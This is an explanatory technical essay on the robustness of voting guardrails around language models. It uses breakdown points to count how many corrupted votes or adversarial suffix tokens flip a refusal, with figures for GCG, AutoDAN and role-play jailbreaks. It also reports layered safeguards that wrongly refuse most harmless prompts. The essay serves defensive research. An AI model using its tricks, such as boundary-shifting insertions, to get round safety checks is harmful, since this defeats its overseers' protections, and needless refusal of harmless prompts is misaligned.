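# How much adversarial content a voting guardrail can tolerate: breakdown points and provable jailbreak defenses

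## What is a voting guardrail, and what does it mean for one to break down?

A voting guardrail is a safety check around a large language model that collects several verdicts on a prompt and refuses the prompt if enough of them are "refuse". Engineers combine redundant sensors in the same way, so that the result is still right when a few of them fail. In robust statistics, which deals with partly wrong data, the standard measure of how much failure a rule can tolerate is its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can force a wrong result.

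### Prompts, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word or a run of odd symbols splits into several. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse.

Many jailbreaks leave the harmful request as it is and add something after it. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, write such a prompt as [G; S], where G is the "goal string", the request itself, and S is the adversarial suffix, a string that the attacker picks because the model answers when it is there. Attackers usually find S by automated search, and the result tends to look like gibberish. Schematically:

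> [a request the model would refuse] [a string of symbols and word fragments]

With the first bracket alone, the model refuses. With both, it answers. Suppose the request is 40 tokens long and the suffix 20. The adversarial share, meaning the fraction of the prompt's tokens that the attacker added or changed to defeat the guardrail, is then 20 out of 60, or one third. The 40 tokens of the request do not count towards it, harmful as they are, because they are the very thing a guardrail ought to detect. (Some jailbreaks rewrite the whole request in ordinary language, and for those the share is much harder to pin down.)

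### Two ways to collect votes

A guardrail is a check placed around a language model to decide whether to refuse a request. *SelfGrader* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate module scores the prompt's safety before the target model responds. If the guardrail relies on a single detector, an attacker who fools that detector gets past the guardrail. Voting is meant to remove this single point of failure, and designers can get the votes in two ways.

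One way to build a voting guardrail is to run the same detector on many altered copies of the prompt. SmoothLLM, the best-known example, makes N copies, changes a random q% of the characters in each, and passes every copy to the language model. A judge then checks each response for harmful content, and the user gets a response that matches the majority verdict. Each copy that produces no harmful answer counts as a vote to refuse. The method relies on adversarial suffixes being fragile. A few random changes often ruin the suffix but leave the request readable, so the model refuses as it would have without the attack.

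The other way is to run several different detectors on the same unaltered prompt, in the hope that they miss different attacks. Some do, as *HE-Guardrail* (2026) shows in tests of three published detectors, adapted to work on encrypted prompts. Against GCG, a widely used search method for adversarial suffixes, the detectors Llama Guard and GradSafe let through 3% and 77% of attacks, respectively. Against AutoDAN, which generates readable jailbreaks, Llama Guard let through 21% and GradSafe 4%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studies how to measure such differences across a whole ensemble of defenses.

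Both designs collect votes and refuse when the number of "refuse" votes reaches a set number, called the refusal threshold. The running example will be a guardrail with ten votes and a refusal threshold of six. The votes are counted the same way whether they come from ten altered copies or ten detectors, but the attacker's task is different in each case.

### The breakdown point

The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the term "breakdown point" in his 1968 doctoral thesis and published it in a journal article, *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). He was using linear approximations to study how an estimate responds to very small amounts of contamination in the data, and he needed to know roughly how far he could trust the approximations. Hampel (2005) recalled in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* that the simplest idea that came to him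 was the distance to the nearest point at which the estimate goes to infinity. He said he was inspired by the "tolerance of extreme values," which J. L. Hodges published in 1967.

Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, give a general form of this first definition. Let T be the rule, P the distribution of the clean data and Q a contaminated distribution. Then

ε\* = the smallest ε such that contaminations Q within distance ε of P can push T(Q) arbitrarily far from T(P).

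This is a statement about whole distributions, in effect about unlimited data. David Donoho and Peter Huber published the version for finite samples in 1983, and it is the one most people now use. Take n data points, let an adversary replace k of them with anything at all, and find the smallest k that does unlimited damage:

breakdown point = (1/n) × the smallest k such that replacing k of the n points can push the result arbitrarily far.

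Hampel saw no need for a general finite-sample definition of the breakdown point, since he thought a well-interpreted asymptotic one was more informative. Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, argued that the asymptotic form may have misled people, because the breakdown point is most useful in small samples. He also pointed out that 1% contamination has entirely different effects in a sample of 10 and in a sample of 1,000. Huber is surely right about guardrails, because an attacker can corrupt only whole votes, and 1% of ten votes is a tenth of a vote.

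The textbook example compares the mean with the median. Suppose ten temperature readings are all near 20 degrees. Replacing one with a million raises the mean to about 100,000, and a larger replacement would raise it further, without limit. Because one bad value is enough, the mean of n readings has a breakdown point of 1/n, here 1/10. The median of ten readings is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth when sorted from lowest to highest. Replacing four readings with a million leaves genuine readings near 20 in both positions. Replacing five makes the sixth value a million, which raises the median to about half a million. *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) gives the median's exact breakdown point as ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. That is 5/10 for ten readings and 6/11 for eleven.

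Davies and Gather prove that no rule whose result shifts along with the data (adding 5 to every reading raises the result by 5) can have a breakdown point above one half in the limit of large samples. Intuitively, once the bad data outnumber the good, no one can tell from the numbers alone which group is which.

Some definitions of the breakdown point let the adversary replace data points, and others let the adversary add them. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, use the additive version, under which the mean of N points breaks down at 1/(N+1) instead of 1/N. A guardrail involves both kinds of change. Its number of votes is fixed, so an attacker can only change votes. But an attacker who appends a suffix adds tokens, so the adversarial share is calculated over the length of the attacked prompt, including the suffix.

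### When the result is only "refuse" or "allow"

None of this carries over directly to a guardrail, because a guardrail's output is bounded. If we code "refuse" as 1 and "allow" as 0, the error can never exceed 1, so under the classical definition the guardrail never breaks down. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (Nienkötter, Vega-Pons and Jiang, 2025) notes that when distances are bounded by a constant, there is no breakdown point, and every rule counts as robust however many inputs are bad.

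That is a defect of the wording, and it doesn't help anyone running a guardrail. Xuming He (2005), in a comment also titled *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, showed how easily the wording can be abused: clipping any estimate to the range from −n to n makes it unbreakable under the literal definition. He advised keeping to the spirit of the definition, in which breakdown means that the result has become uninformative or unusable. He added that what this means has to be defined anew for statistical tests and classification rules.

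For a yes-or-no decision the natural meaning is that the decision flips. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, building on work by Zhang from 1996, define the breakdown point of a test as the smallest fraction of observations that someone must change to reverse its outcome. They also define a separate version for each direction. Their setting is hypothesis testing, but the definition needs only a rule that turns n inputs into 0 or 1, and a voting guardrail is such a rule. For a prompt that the guardrail would refuse if nobody interfered with the votes:

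breakdown point = (1/n) × the smallest number of votes whose change turns "refuse" into "allow".

Someone might also want to make a guardrail refuse harmless prompts, but a jailbreak only requires changing its decision from "refuse" to "allow".

Unlike the breakdown point of the mean or the median, the breakdown point under this definition depends on the votes actually cast. In the running example, suppose all ten uncorrupted votes are "refuse". An attacker must change five of them to bring the count below six, so the breakdown point is 5/10. Suppose instead that the harmful request is borderline and only seven votes are "refuse". Now two changes are enough, and the breakdown point is 2/10. It is lower because the margin, the distance by which the uncorrupted vote lies above the refusal threshold, is smaller. Ke and Avella Medina find the same pattern in simulated tests, where the fraction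 needed to overturn a rejection grows with the strength of the effect.

A high breakdown point also doesn't make a guardrail useful by itself. Lecué and Lerasle point out that an estimator that returns the same number whatever the data has a breakdown point of 1. The corresponding guardrail refuses every prompt, so attackers can't change its decision, but legitimate users can't use the model either.

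### Votes, perturbed characters and adversarial tokens

Discussions of these defenses use percentages of three different things, which are easy to confuse. The earlier prompt has 40 tokens of request and 20 of suffix. If we assume for simplicity that every token is four characters long, the prompt has 240 characters. A SmoothLLM-type guardrail makes ten copies of it and changes 10% of the characters in each.

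| Quantity | Who controls it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tokens | the attacker | 20 of 60 tokens (33%) |
| Perturbed characters | the defender | 24 of 240 characters in each copy (10%) |
| Corrupted votes | neither side directly | anywhere from 0 to 10 of 10 votes |

The 10% is the share of the prompt's characters that the defense changes, not the share of adversarial characters it can withstand. SmoothLLM spreads its changes over the whole prompt because it isn't given the location of any suffix, so on average 8 of the 24 changed characters fall in the suffix and 16 in the request.

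The breakdown point limits the number of corrupted votes, which are votes whose value the attacker can set. The adversarial share does not determine this number. In the example, all ten copies contain most of the suffix, so none yields a clean vote, meaning a vote cast on text without any adversarial token. Yet the attacker controls no votes if changing eight characters ruins the suffix, and may control all ten if the suffix survives, even though the adversarial share is one third in both cases. With ten different detectors, each receives all 20 adversarial tokens, and the number of corrupted votes depends on how many detectors the same suffix can fool.

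### Certificates and measured success rates

Most evidence about guardrails is an attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that obtain a harmful answer. This rate covers only the attacks that were tested, and a guardrail that stops one attack may not stop another. In the HE-Guardrail experiments, Llama Guard cut the success rate of GCG, a suffix attack, from 13.0% to 2.0%, but it barely changed the success rate of ActorAttack, which works through a conversation of several turns, from 16.3% to 16.2%.

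A certificate is a proof that the verdict holds against every attack of a stated kind and size, including attacks that nobody has yet invented. A typical certificate would guarantee that the guardrail still refuses a particular prompt if the attacker appends at most 20 tokens to it. That guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who appends 21 tokens, or who appends none and rephrases the request. When a guardrail alters its copies at random, the guarantee is usually a probability. Robey and colleagues, for example, calculate a "defense success probability", the chance over the defense's own random choices that a given attack fails. A proof can also rest on an assumption about the attack, as theirs does, and it then covers only attacks that satisfy the assumption.

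Certifying a voting guardrail requires both its breakdown point and a bound on how many votes an attack can corrupt. When all ten votes in the running example start as "refuse", the verdict survives any four corrupted votes. A proof that a 20-token suffix never corrupts more than four would therefore certify the guardrail against every such suffix. Counting votes is simple arithmetic, but it is harder to bound how many votes a given number of tokens can corrupt, and published defenses do this by making different assumptions about how attacks behave. We still need to determine how large an adversarial share a voting guardrail can tolerate before its verdict flips, and whether real attacks satisfy the assumptions behind the proofs.

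## How many corrupted votes can a median, a trimmed mean or a majority vote survive?

Take a guardrail that refuses a prompt when at least r of its N votes are "refuse". An attacker who wants to get a harmful prompt through has to bring the number of refuse votes down to r − 1. If all N votes would otherwise be "refuse", the attacker must change N − (r − 1), or N − r + 1, of them. Someone with the opposite aim, a refusal of a harmless prompt on which every vote is "allow", has to produce r refuse votes and so must change r. When we add the two numbers, r cancels out:

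(N − r + 1) + r = N + 1.

With ten votes the total is always 11, wherever the designer puts the refusal threshold.

| Refusal threshold r (of 10) | Corrupted votes that suppress a unanimous refusal | Corrupted votes that force a false refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any single vote refuses) | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 (the running example) | 5 | 6 |
| 10 (every vote must agree) | 1 | 10 |

Divided by ten, each entry is a breakdown point in votes. The guardrail survives one corrupted vote fewer than the number shown.

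No fixed rule can raise this total above N + 1 if it refuses when all N votes are "refuse" and allows when all N are "allow". If all the votes start as "refuse" and switch to "allow" one at a time, the verdict must flip at some step j, so j changes are enough to suppress the refusal. Just before that step, the verdict was still "refuse" with only N − j + 1 refuse votes. An attacker who starts with all votes at "allow" can therefore force a refusal with N − j + 1 changes. The two numbers again add up to N + 1, and a badly designed rule may be flipped with even fewer changes.

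The smaller of the two tolerances can therefore never exceed (N + 1)/2, the familiar ceiling of one half. Acharya, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation for Random Graphs*, find the same ceiling for another kind of yes-or-no data, whether two nodes of a network are connected. A guardrail with r = 1 withstands nine corrupted votes out of ten in one direction only because it tolerates none in the other.

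### What it costs to refuse on a single vote

Setting r = 1 makes jailbreaks hardest, because the attacker must suppress every refusal, but it also lets one detector's mistake block a harmless prompt with no attacker involved. Suppose ten detectors each wrongly refuse 10% of harmless prompts, independently of one another. With r = 1 the guardrail refuses 65% of harmless prompts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), while with r = 6 it refuses about one in 7,000.

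*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven safeguards around the model Vicuna-7B, any one of which could block a prompt. The full set cut the success rate of a genetic search for readable jailbreaks from 74% to 2%, but it also refused 83% of 100 harmless prompts and 398 of 400 in a second collection. One of the seven, a guard model trained to classify harmful text, cut attack success to 3% on its own, with 26% false refusals. Adding the other six therefore lowered attack success by about one percentage point and more than tripled the false refusals.

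Counting the members' separate votes would have underestimated how many harmless prompts the assembled set refuses. Tested separately, the seven members each refused between 8% and 39% of the harmless prompts, and 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one member. Only the assembled set refused the remaining 23 prompts. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, so they interact with the others in ways that a count of independent votes doesn't include.

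A majority vote would not have helped here. Five of the seven safeguards return a block-or-allow decision. On the readable jailbreaks, the guard model blocked 96% and the other four blocked none, so a rule requiring three of the five to block would have let them all through. Majority has the best two-sided tolerance for five votes, but that tolerance applies only when most votes are right before anyone corrupts them.

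Other uses of AI judges show the same trade-off. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three language models graded a benchmark of 1,000 proofs. Requiring all three to pass a proof, instead of any two, raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct by 11 percentage points but lowered the share of correct proofs that were accepted by 13.5 points. Larger unanimous juries are stricter still. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) found that unanimous juries of four or five models seldom accepted an incorrect query but also accepted fewer correct ones.

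Statisticians call the smallest contaminated fraction that can force a false alarm a test's level breakdown point, and the smallest that can hide a real effect its power breakdown point. *Three-group variance-ratio tests for heteroscedasticity in linear regression* (2026) reports both for a test of whether the noise in a dataset is uneven, because together they show how many gross errors the test can tolerate. A guardrail's documentation should also report both, because a single figure such as "tolerates 90% corrupted votes" could describe a guardrail that can refuse every request because of one faulty detector.

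### On yes-or-no votes, the choice of average hardly matters

For yes-or-no votes with the cut-off at one half, a median or a trimmed mean gives the same decision as a plain average. Both are alternatives to the average from robust statistics. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

To see why, code "refuse" as 1 and "allow" as 0, and let k of the N votes be "refuse". The mean is k/N. Now trim a share β from each end, where βN is a whole number. As long as there are at least βN votes of each kind, trimming removes βN zeros and βN ones, which leaves k − βN ones among N(1 − 2β) votes. If the guardrail refuses when the trimmed mean is at least τ, the condition is

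(k − βN) / (N(1 − 2β)) ≥ τ, or equivalently k/N ≥ β + τ(1 − 2β).

A trimmed mean with cut-off τ is equivalent to a plain count with a threshold of β + τ(1 − 2β). For any τ above 0, this holds even when one kind of vote makes up less than a fraction β of the total, so that trimming removes all of it. At τ = 1/2 the threshold is 1/2 whatever β is, so the trimmed mean gives the same verdict as a majority vote. The median does too, because it is the most extreme trimmed mean, with only the middle one or two votes left. They agree even in a five-five tie, where the mean, trimmed mean and median all equal exactly one half.

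At any other cut-off, trimming moves the effective threshold towards one half. With τ = 0.8 and ten votes, the plain mean needs eight refuse votes. Trimming 20% from each end lowers the effective threshold to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, so seven are enough, and with the median six are enough. To suppress a unanimous refusal, an attacker must therefore corrupt four votes under the trimmed mean or five under the median, compared with three under the plain mean. However, the number of votes that force a false refusal also drops, from eight to seven or six. Counting votes and choosing a lower r would produce exactly the same guardrail.

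When every grade is 0 or 1 and the question is whether more than half are 1, the mean and the median tolerate exactly the same number of corrupted votes. Published breakdown points can suggest otherwise. For elections in which voters grade the candidates, *Deepest Voting* (Aubin, Gannaz and colleagues, 2021) lists breakdown points of 1/n for the mean of n grades and 1/2 for the median, as a measure of sensitivity to extreme votes. The 1/n figure comes from the case where grades are unbounded.

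### Numerical scores

The choice of average matters when detectors return scores. Suppose ten detectors each give a harmful prompt a score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the guardrail refuses when the average is at least 0.5. The attacker sets some of the scores to 0, the lowest value allowed. In a second version of the example, scores have no lower limit. The table shows how many corrupted scores make each rule fail.

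| Rule | Corrupted scores set to 0 | Corrupted scores without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 1 |
| 20% trimmed mean | 5 | 3 |
| Median | 5 | 5 |

With three zeros the mean is 5.6/10 = 0.56, and with four it is 4.8/10 = 0.48. The trimmed mean drops the two lowest and two highest scores and averages the middle six. With four zeros, two remain among those six and the average is 3.2/6 = 0.53. With five, three remain and the average is 2.4/6 = 0.40. The median is still 0.8 with four zeros but falls to 0.4 with five.

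If scores have no lower limit, one score of −3 is enough to bring the mean down to 0.42. Two such scores don't affect the trimmed mean, which discards them, but a third stays in and can pull the average as low as the attacker likes. The attacker needs five to do the same to the median. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* gives the breakdown point of a mean that trims a share α of the scores at each end as (⌊αn⌋ + 1)/n, which is 3/10 here.

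Such formulas can differ by one vote between papers. *Robust Distributed Estimation* (Van Elst, Colin and Clémençon, 2025) defines the breakdown point as the fraction that breaks an estimator, but its formula for the same trimmed mean, ⌊αn⌋/n, is the fraction the mean survives. For the median of ten values, *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) gives 0.4 where the definition used here gives 0.5, because it counts the largest fraction survived. The difference is negligible in a sample of thousands, but with ten votes it is ten percentage points.

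How much better the median does than the mean on bounded scores depends on how confident the detectors are. If the uncorrupted scores all equal s, the corrupted scores are all 0 and the cut-off is c, the mean fails once the corrupted fraction exceeds 1 − c/s. With ten detectors and c = 0.5, that fraction is 37.5% at s = 0.8, so four corrupted scores are enough. At s = 0.6 it is under 17%, and two are enough, while the median still takes five. The mean fails sooner because uncorrupted scores that are only slightly above the cut-off can offset few zeros.

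The drawback is that the median ignores how confident the scores are. Suppose four detectors are certain that a prompt is harmful (1.0) and six score it 0.45, just below the cut-off. The mean is 0.67, so the guardrail refuses, but the median is 0.45 and the prompt goes through, even without an attacker. I don't think either is better in general. The choice depends on whether strong scores from a minority are usually right.

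A common way of combining probabilities produces unlimited scores. Some classifiers work internally with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which has no upper or lower bound. A guardrail might average the log-odds from ten detectors and refuse when the result is above even odds. Nine detectors that each score 0.8, or odds of four to one, have combined odds of 4⁹, or about 262,000 to one. The tenth outweighs them all if it puts the probability of harm below roughly four in a million. Limiting each score to a fixed range before averaging removes this problem with almost no downside.

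Trimming also does little against corrupted scores that look ordinary. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust Multivariate Mean Estimation*, note that a trimmed mean withstands very large or very small corrupted values but not every other damaging change. In the example, an attacker with five corrupted scores can defeat the mean, the trimmed mean and the median with any value below 0.2, not just zero, and a detector that has missed an attack might well return 0.15. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that a variant of the trimmed mean has the smallest possible worst-case error, up to a constant factor, when the clean data are known only to have finite variance. That error still grows with the square root of the corrupted fraction.

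### Honest mistakes use up the tolerance

So far every uncorrupted vote has been right. Real detectors miss attacks, and each miss narrows the margin. If h of the N votes on a harmful prompt would be "refuse" without interference, the attacker has to change h − r + 1 of them. In terms of shares, if a fraction a of the votes is correct, a majority rule survives as long as the corrupted fraction stays below about

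a − 1/2.

With 80% correct votes, the tolerance is therefore about 30% instead of 50%. For a general refusal threshold it is about a − r/N.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as the output of a tool. At their default cut-offs, two dedicated detectors and two general-purpose language models used as judges caught between 59% and 87% of the attacks in one test set. If a guardrail's votes were correct at those rates, a majority vote would tolerate between 9% and 37% corrupted votes. On another set, one of the dedicated detectors caught only 9% of the attacks, and a majority vote with that accuracy would fail even if the attacker corrupted no votes.

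The formula describes an average prompt, but with few votes, the number of correct ones varies a lot between prompts. Suppose each of ten votes is independently correct with probability 0.8, and the threshold is six. On average eight votes are correct, but the guardrail withstands two corrupted votes on only 68% of harmful prompts, because on the others seven or fewer votes were correct to begin with. It withstands one corrupted vote on 88% of harmful prompts and three on 38%. If the detectors made the same mistakes, the number of correct votes would vary even more.

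These limits also assume that the attacker corrupts votes that would have been correct. If the corrupted votes are chosen at random, some would have been wrong anyway, and corrupting those gains the attacker nothing. Corrupting a fraction c of the votes then leaves a(1 − c) correct, which stays above one half as long as c < 1 − 1/(2a). For a = 0.8, that allows 37.5% instead of 30%. The earlier variance-ratio test shows a similar gap between worst-case and random corruption. Its level breakdown point is about 8% of the observations, yet in simulations 10% contamination raised the false alarm rate only mildly, because the bad values were scattered. A certificate has to use the worst case unless the attacker provably cannot choose which votes are corrupted. Whether the attacker can choose depends on how adversarial tokens corrupt votes.

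### In what sense majority is the best rule

The total of N + 1 already favors a simple count, but a stronger result covers every possible pattern of votes, not only the unanimous ones. Heilman (2021), in *Designing Stable Elections*, considers two-candidate elections with an odd number of voters. He calls a rule balanced if each candidate wins under exactly half of the 2ᴺ possible patterns. For every k, majority has the fewest patterns of any balanced rule in which an adversary can alter the outcome by changing k votes.

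The proof, which Heilman credits to Daniel Kane, is geometric. Each pattern of votes is a point, and two points are adjacent if they differ in one vote. A rule divides the points into a "refuse" region and an "allow" region, and an adversary who can change k votes can flip the outcome for the patterns within k steps of the border. Harper's inequality implies that, among regions containing half the points, the one that majority picks out has the fewest points close to its border, much as a circle has the shortest boundary of any shape with the same area.

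A nested vote can be overturned with fewer corrupted votes than a straight majority. Suppose nine detectors form three groups of three, each group decides by majority, and the majority of groups sets the verdict. An electoral college works this way, and an engineer might easily build such a system by combining three existing guardrails. To suppress a unanimous refusal, an attacker needs two votes in each of two groups, or four in all, compared with five under a straight majority of nine. Of the 512 possible vote patterns, a single changed vote can alter the nested verdict in 360 (70%) and the straight majority verdict in 252 (49%).

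Two assumptions limit the theorem's use to a guardrail designer. It gives all vote patterns equal weight, whereas votes on real prompts presumably cluster near agreement. It also compares only balanced rules, whereas an operator who minds a missed attack more than a false refusal may prefer an unbalanced one. Heilman's extension to unbalanced rules helps with this second limit. For any r, the rule "refuse on at least r votes" leaves the adversary fewer patterns to exploit than other rules that refuse on the same number of patterns. The designer can therefore choose r by weighing missed attacks against false refusals, and has good reason to count votes equally once r is fixed. Heilman knows of no equivalent result for votes with more than two options, such as "refuse", "allow" and "send to a human".

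### Why the limit is not one third

A majority vote of ten survives four corrupted voters, which is more than readers who know distributed computing may expect. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in 1982 that n computers can reach agreement despite f faulty ones only if n ≥ 3f + 1. The faulty computers, called Byzantine, may do anything. *Fortytwo* (2025) cites this theorem for a network of cooperating AI models. Under that limit, ten voters could include only three corrupted ones.

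The computers in the theorem, by contrast, have no central vote counter. Each has to work out the result from the messages it receives, and a faulty computer can send different messages to different recipients. Suppose there are three computers, A, B and C, and C is faulty. A votes "refuse" and B votes "allow". C sends a "refuse" vote to A and an "allow" vote to B. A then counts two votes for "refuse" and B counts two for "allow", even though both followed the rules.

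*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) gives the usual derivation of the limit. Suppose a decision needs the approval of q of n computers. Since f faulty ones may never answer, q cannot exceed n − f. Any two groups of q share at least 2q − n members, and at least one of these must be honest, or the two groups could approve contradictory decisions. So 2q − n must be greater than f. Setting q to its maximum, n − f, gives n − 2f > f, which means n ≥ 3f + 1. With five computers, only one may be faulty.

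In an ordinary voting guardrail, all the votes go to one program, which counts them and issues one verdict. A corrupted detector can submit a false vote, but it can't send contradictory votes to different recipients. The limit therefore goes back to a plain majority, and five votes survive two corrupted ones. The same distinction appears in research on distributed systems. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) reports that existing protocols need 2f + 1 participants to tolerate f faulty ones if each participant has a trusted component, and 3f + 1 if not. According to *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021), a fully connected network of peers can do without a central server by imitating one, provided that fewer than a third of the peers are faulty (f < n/3).

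A voting system may use a two-thirds threshold even when no theorem requires it. In *TRUST* (2026), a design for auditing AI reasoning, a blockchain program counts the auditors' votes, weighted by the money each has staked, and passes a step if at least 66% approve. *TRUST* presents this threshold as ensuring Byzantine fault tolerance. With ten equally weighted auditors, a step needs seven approvals, so four corrupted auditors can block a correct step, but it takes seven to pass a step that all the others reject. This is the r-of-N trade-off with r = 7, and the designers could have chosen a different r.

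The one-third limit applies again if several machines tally the votes separately and have to agree on the verdict, as they might in a service spread over many servers with no common authority. All of these tolerances also assume that the counting program is sound. An attacker who can only write prompts normally has no access to that program, but one who controls it can set the verdict without corrupting any votes.

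## How many votes can one adversarial token corrupt?

An adversarial token can corrupt a vote only if the voter receives it as input. A voter here is one detector, or one run of a detector on one altered copy of the prompt. To convert the number of corrupted votes a guardrail can tolerate into a number of tokens, we need to know how many voters receive any given token. That number can range from one to all of the voters, and designers set it when they choose which part of the prompt each voter receives.

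### When every voter reads the whole prompt

If ten detectors each read the whole prompt, every adversarial token can affect all ten votes. Suppose all ten recognize every harmful request unless the prompt contains one particular odd token. A majority vote among them then has a breakdown point of 5/10 in votes but 1/L in tokens, where L is the number of tokens in the prompt. Real suffixes usually need many tokens, and ten different detectors are unlikely to share such a simple blind spot, but this depends on the detectors and can't be established by counting votes.

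Slightly altered copies have the same weakness. In the earlier SmoothLLM-type example, the guardrail changes 10% of the characters in each copy. A four-character token survives intact in about 65% of the copies, so a single token can reach a majority of the votes. A certificate for this design needs a further assumption about how easily the attack breaks when characters change.

### Disjoint blocks

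Suppose a guardrail cuts a 200-token prompt into 20 blocks of ten tokens, gives each block to one voter, and refuses the prompt if at least 11 voters vote to refuse. Each overwritten token can change only one vote. If all 20 voters would refuse the original text, an attacker has to change ten votes to get the prompt accepted. The guardrail therefore still refuses after nine tokens, or 4.5% of the prompt, are overwritten, wherever they are.

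The guardrail survives many more adversarial tokens if they are next to each other, because neighboring tokens mostly share a block. The attacker can reach the most blocks by starting on the last token of one. From there, a run of 81 tokens covers that token and the next eight blocks, and an 82nd token would reach a tenth block. So the guardrail survives any contiguous run of up to 81 tokens, about 40% of the prompt. In general, a guardrail that survives c corrupted votes with blocks of B tokens survives c scattered tokens or a contiguous run of (c − 1)B + 1.

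In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) prove the scattered version for classifiers in general. Their voters use disjoint sets of input features, so each corrupted feature changes at most one vote, and the verdict stays the same if the number of corrupted features is at most half the gap between the top two vote counts. Image defenses use contiguity in the same way against adversarial patches. For text, *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (2022) takes a majority vote over successive windows of a document, and erase-and-check uses contiguity more directly by deleting possible suffixes.

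The weak point is the assumption that all 20 voters would refuse. A block of ten tokens might contain only "write a detailed guide that explains step by step how", which is harmless. If only 14 of the 20 blocks look harmful by themselves, the guardrail still refuses after an attacker overwrites any three tokens, or any 21 consecutive tokens.

Insertions are a separate problem because they shift the block boundaries. If the attacker adds one token at the beginning, the second voter reads tokens 10 to 19 of the original prompt instead of 11 to 20, and every later block shifts by one token too. Only one block contains an adversarial token, but the text in all 20 has changed. A phrase that revealed a harmful request may now be split between two voters. The certificate was computed from votes on the old blocks, so it doesn't cover votes on the new ones.

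A suffix is less disruptive if the guardrail counts fixed-length blocks from the start of the prompt, because the existing boundaries don't move. A 40-token request fills four blocks of ten. A 30-token suffix adds three more, and four refusals out of seven are a majority, so the tolerated adversarial share is 30 out of 70, or 43%. An attacker who knows the design will also insert a token at the front to shift the boundaries.

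*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) avoids moving boundaries by grouping words without regard to their position. It defends text classifiers against backdoors, which are trigger words that an attacker plants in the training data and later uses to control the output. A hash function, which turns each word into a fixed but arbitrary number, assigns the word to one of m groups, and each group goes to its own voter. An inserted word therefore affects only one group, even if the attacker repeats it 50 times. The voters also sort their words into a fixed order, so rearranging the sentence doesn't change their votes.

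The drawback is that each voter sees only a small, scrambled sample of the vocabulary. Pei and colleagues tested three, five and seven groups on texts averaging 14 to 38 words, and note that each voter becomes less accurate as the number of groups grows. With seven groups, a majority vote that starts out unanimous survives three trigger words. Surviving a suffix of 20 different tokens would take 41 groups, which would leave each voter an average of less than one token of a 40-token request.

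### Random subsets

In the third design, each voter reads h tokens drawn at random from the prompt's L tokens, of which t are adversarial. A vote is clean if the draw misses all t. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, there are C(L, h) possible draws, and C(L − t, h) of them contain no adversarial token. So

chance of a clean vote = C(L − t, h) / C(L, h) ≈ (1 − s)^h,

where s = t/L is the adversarial share. The approximation treats the h draws as independent, each missing the adversarial tokens with probability 1 − s. It also takes for granted that someone could say which tokens are adversarial. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, point out that role-play and similar jailbreaks contain no small set of tokens whose removal would disarm them.

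Suppose the voters are perfect, in that every clean vote on a harmful prompt is "refuse", and the attacker controls all the others. With many votes, a majority rule then holds as long as (1 − s)^h is above one half, which means

s < 1 − 2^(−1/h).

If refusal requires a share τ of the votes, the limit becomes 1 − τ^(1/h). By the same reasoning, an adversarial share of 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/h) can force the guardrail to refuse a harmless prompt.

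| Tokens each voter reads | Share tolerated under majority | Share tolerated at τ = 0.1 | Share that forces a false refusal at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 21% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 4.5% | 0.2% |

The majority column is close to 0.69/h once h is more than a few tokens, so the average voter can read at most about 0.7 adversarial tokens before the majority fails.

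In the running example, a 40-token request has a 20-token suffix. If each voter reads one token, two thirds of the votes are clean. If each reads two, only 44% are clean, which is less than a majority. Lowering the threshold to 10% allows voters to read up to five tokens, but that is still very little text for recognizing a dangerous request.

Some defenses use a threshold that low. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) ran the Robustly Aligned LLM, a jailbreak defense that votes on randomly perturbed copies of the prompt, with τ = 0.1. The defense reduced the measured attack success rate to 1% for GCG, 10% for AutoDAN and 32% for DAN, a collection of role-play prompts. The low threshold works only if clean voters wrongly refuse harmless fragments less than 10% of the time, because with many votes the share of refusals on a harmless prompt approaches the voters' error rate.

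### Imperfect voters

Now suppose only a share a of the votes on the original text are "refuse". The remaining margin depends on whether the attacker overwrites tokens or adds them.

An attacker who overwrites tokens can aim at the words that voters relied on. In the worst case, every vote that the attack touches was a correct one, so the refuse share falls from a to a minus the share of corrupted votes. The guardrail holds if

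a − (1 − (1 − s)^h) > τ.

When τ = 1/2, this is the earlier rule that the fraction of corrupted votes must stay below a − 1/2. If each voter reads ten tokens, lowering a from 1 to 0.8 reduces the tolerated share of adversarial tokens from 6.7% to 3.5%.

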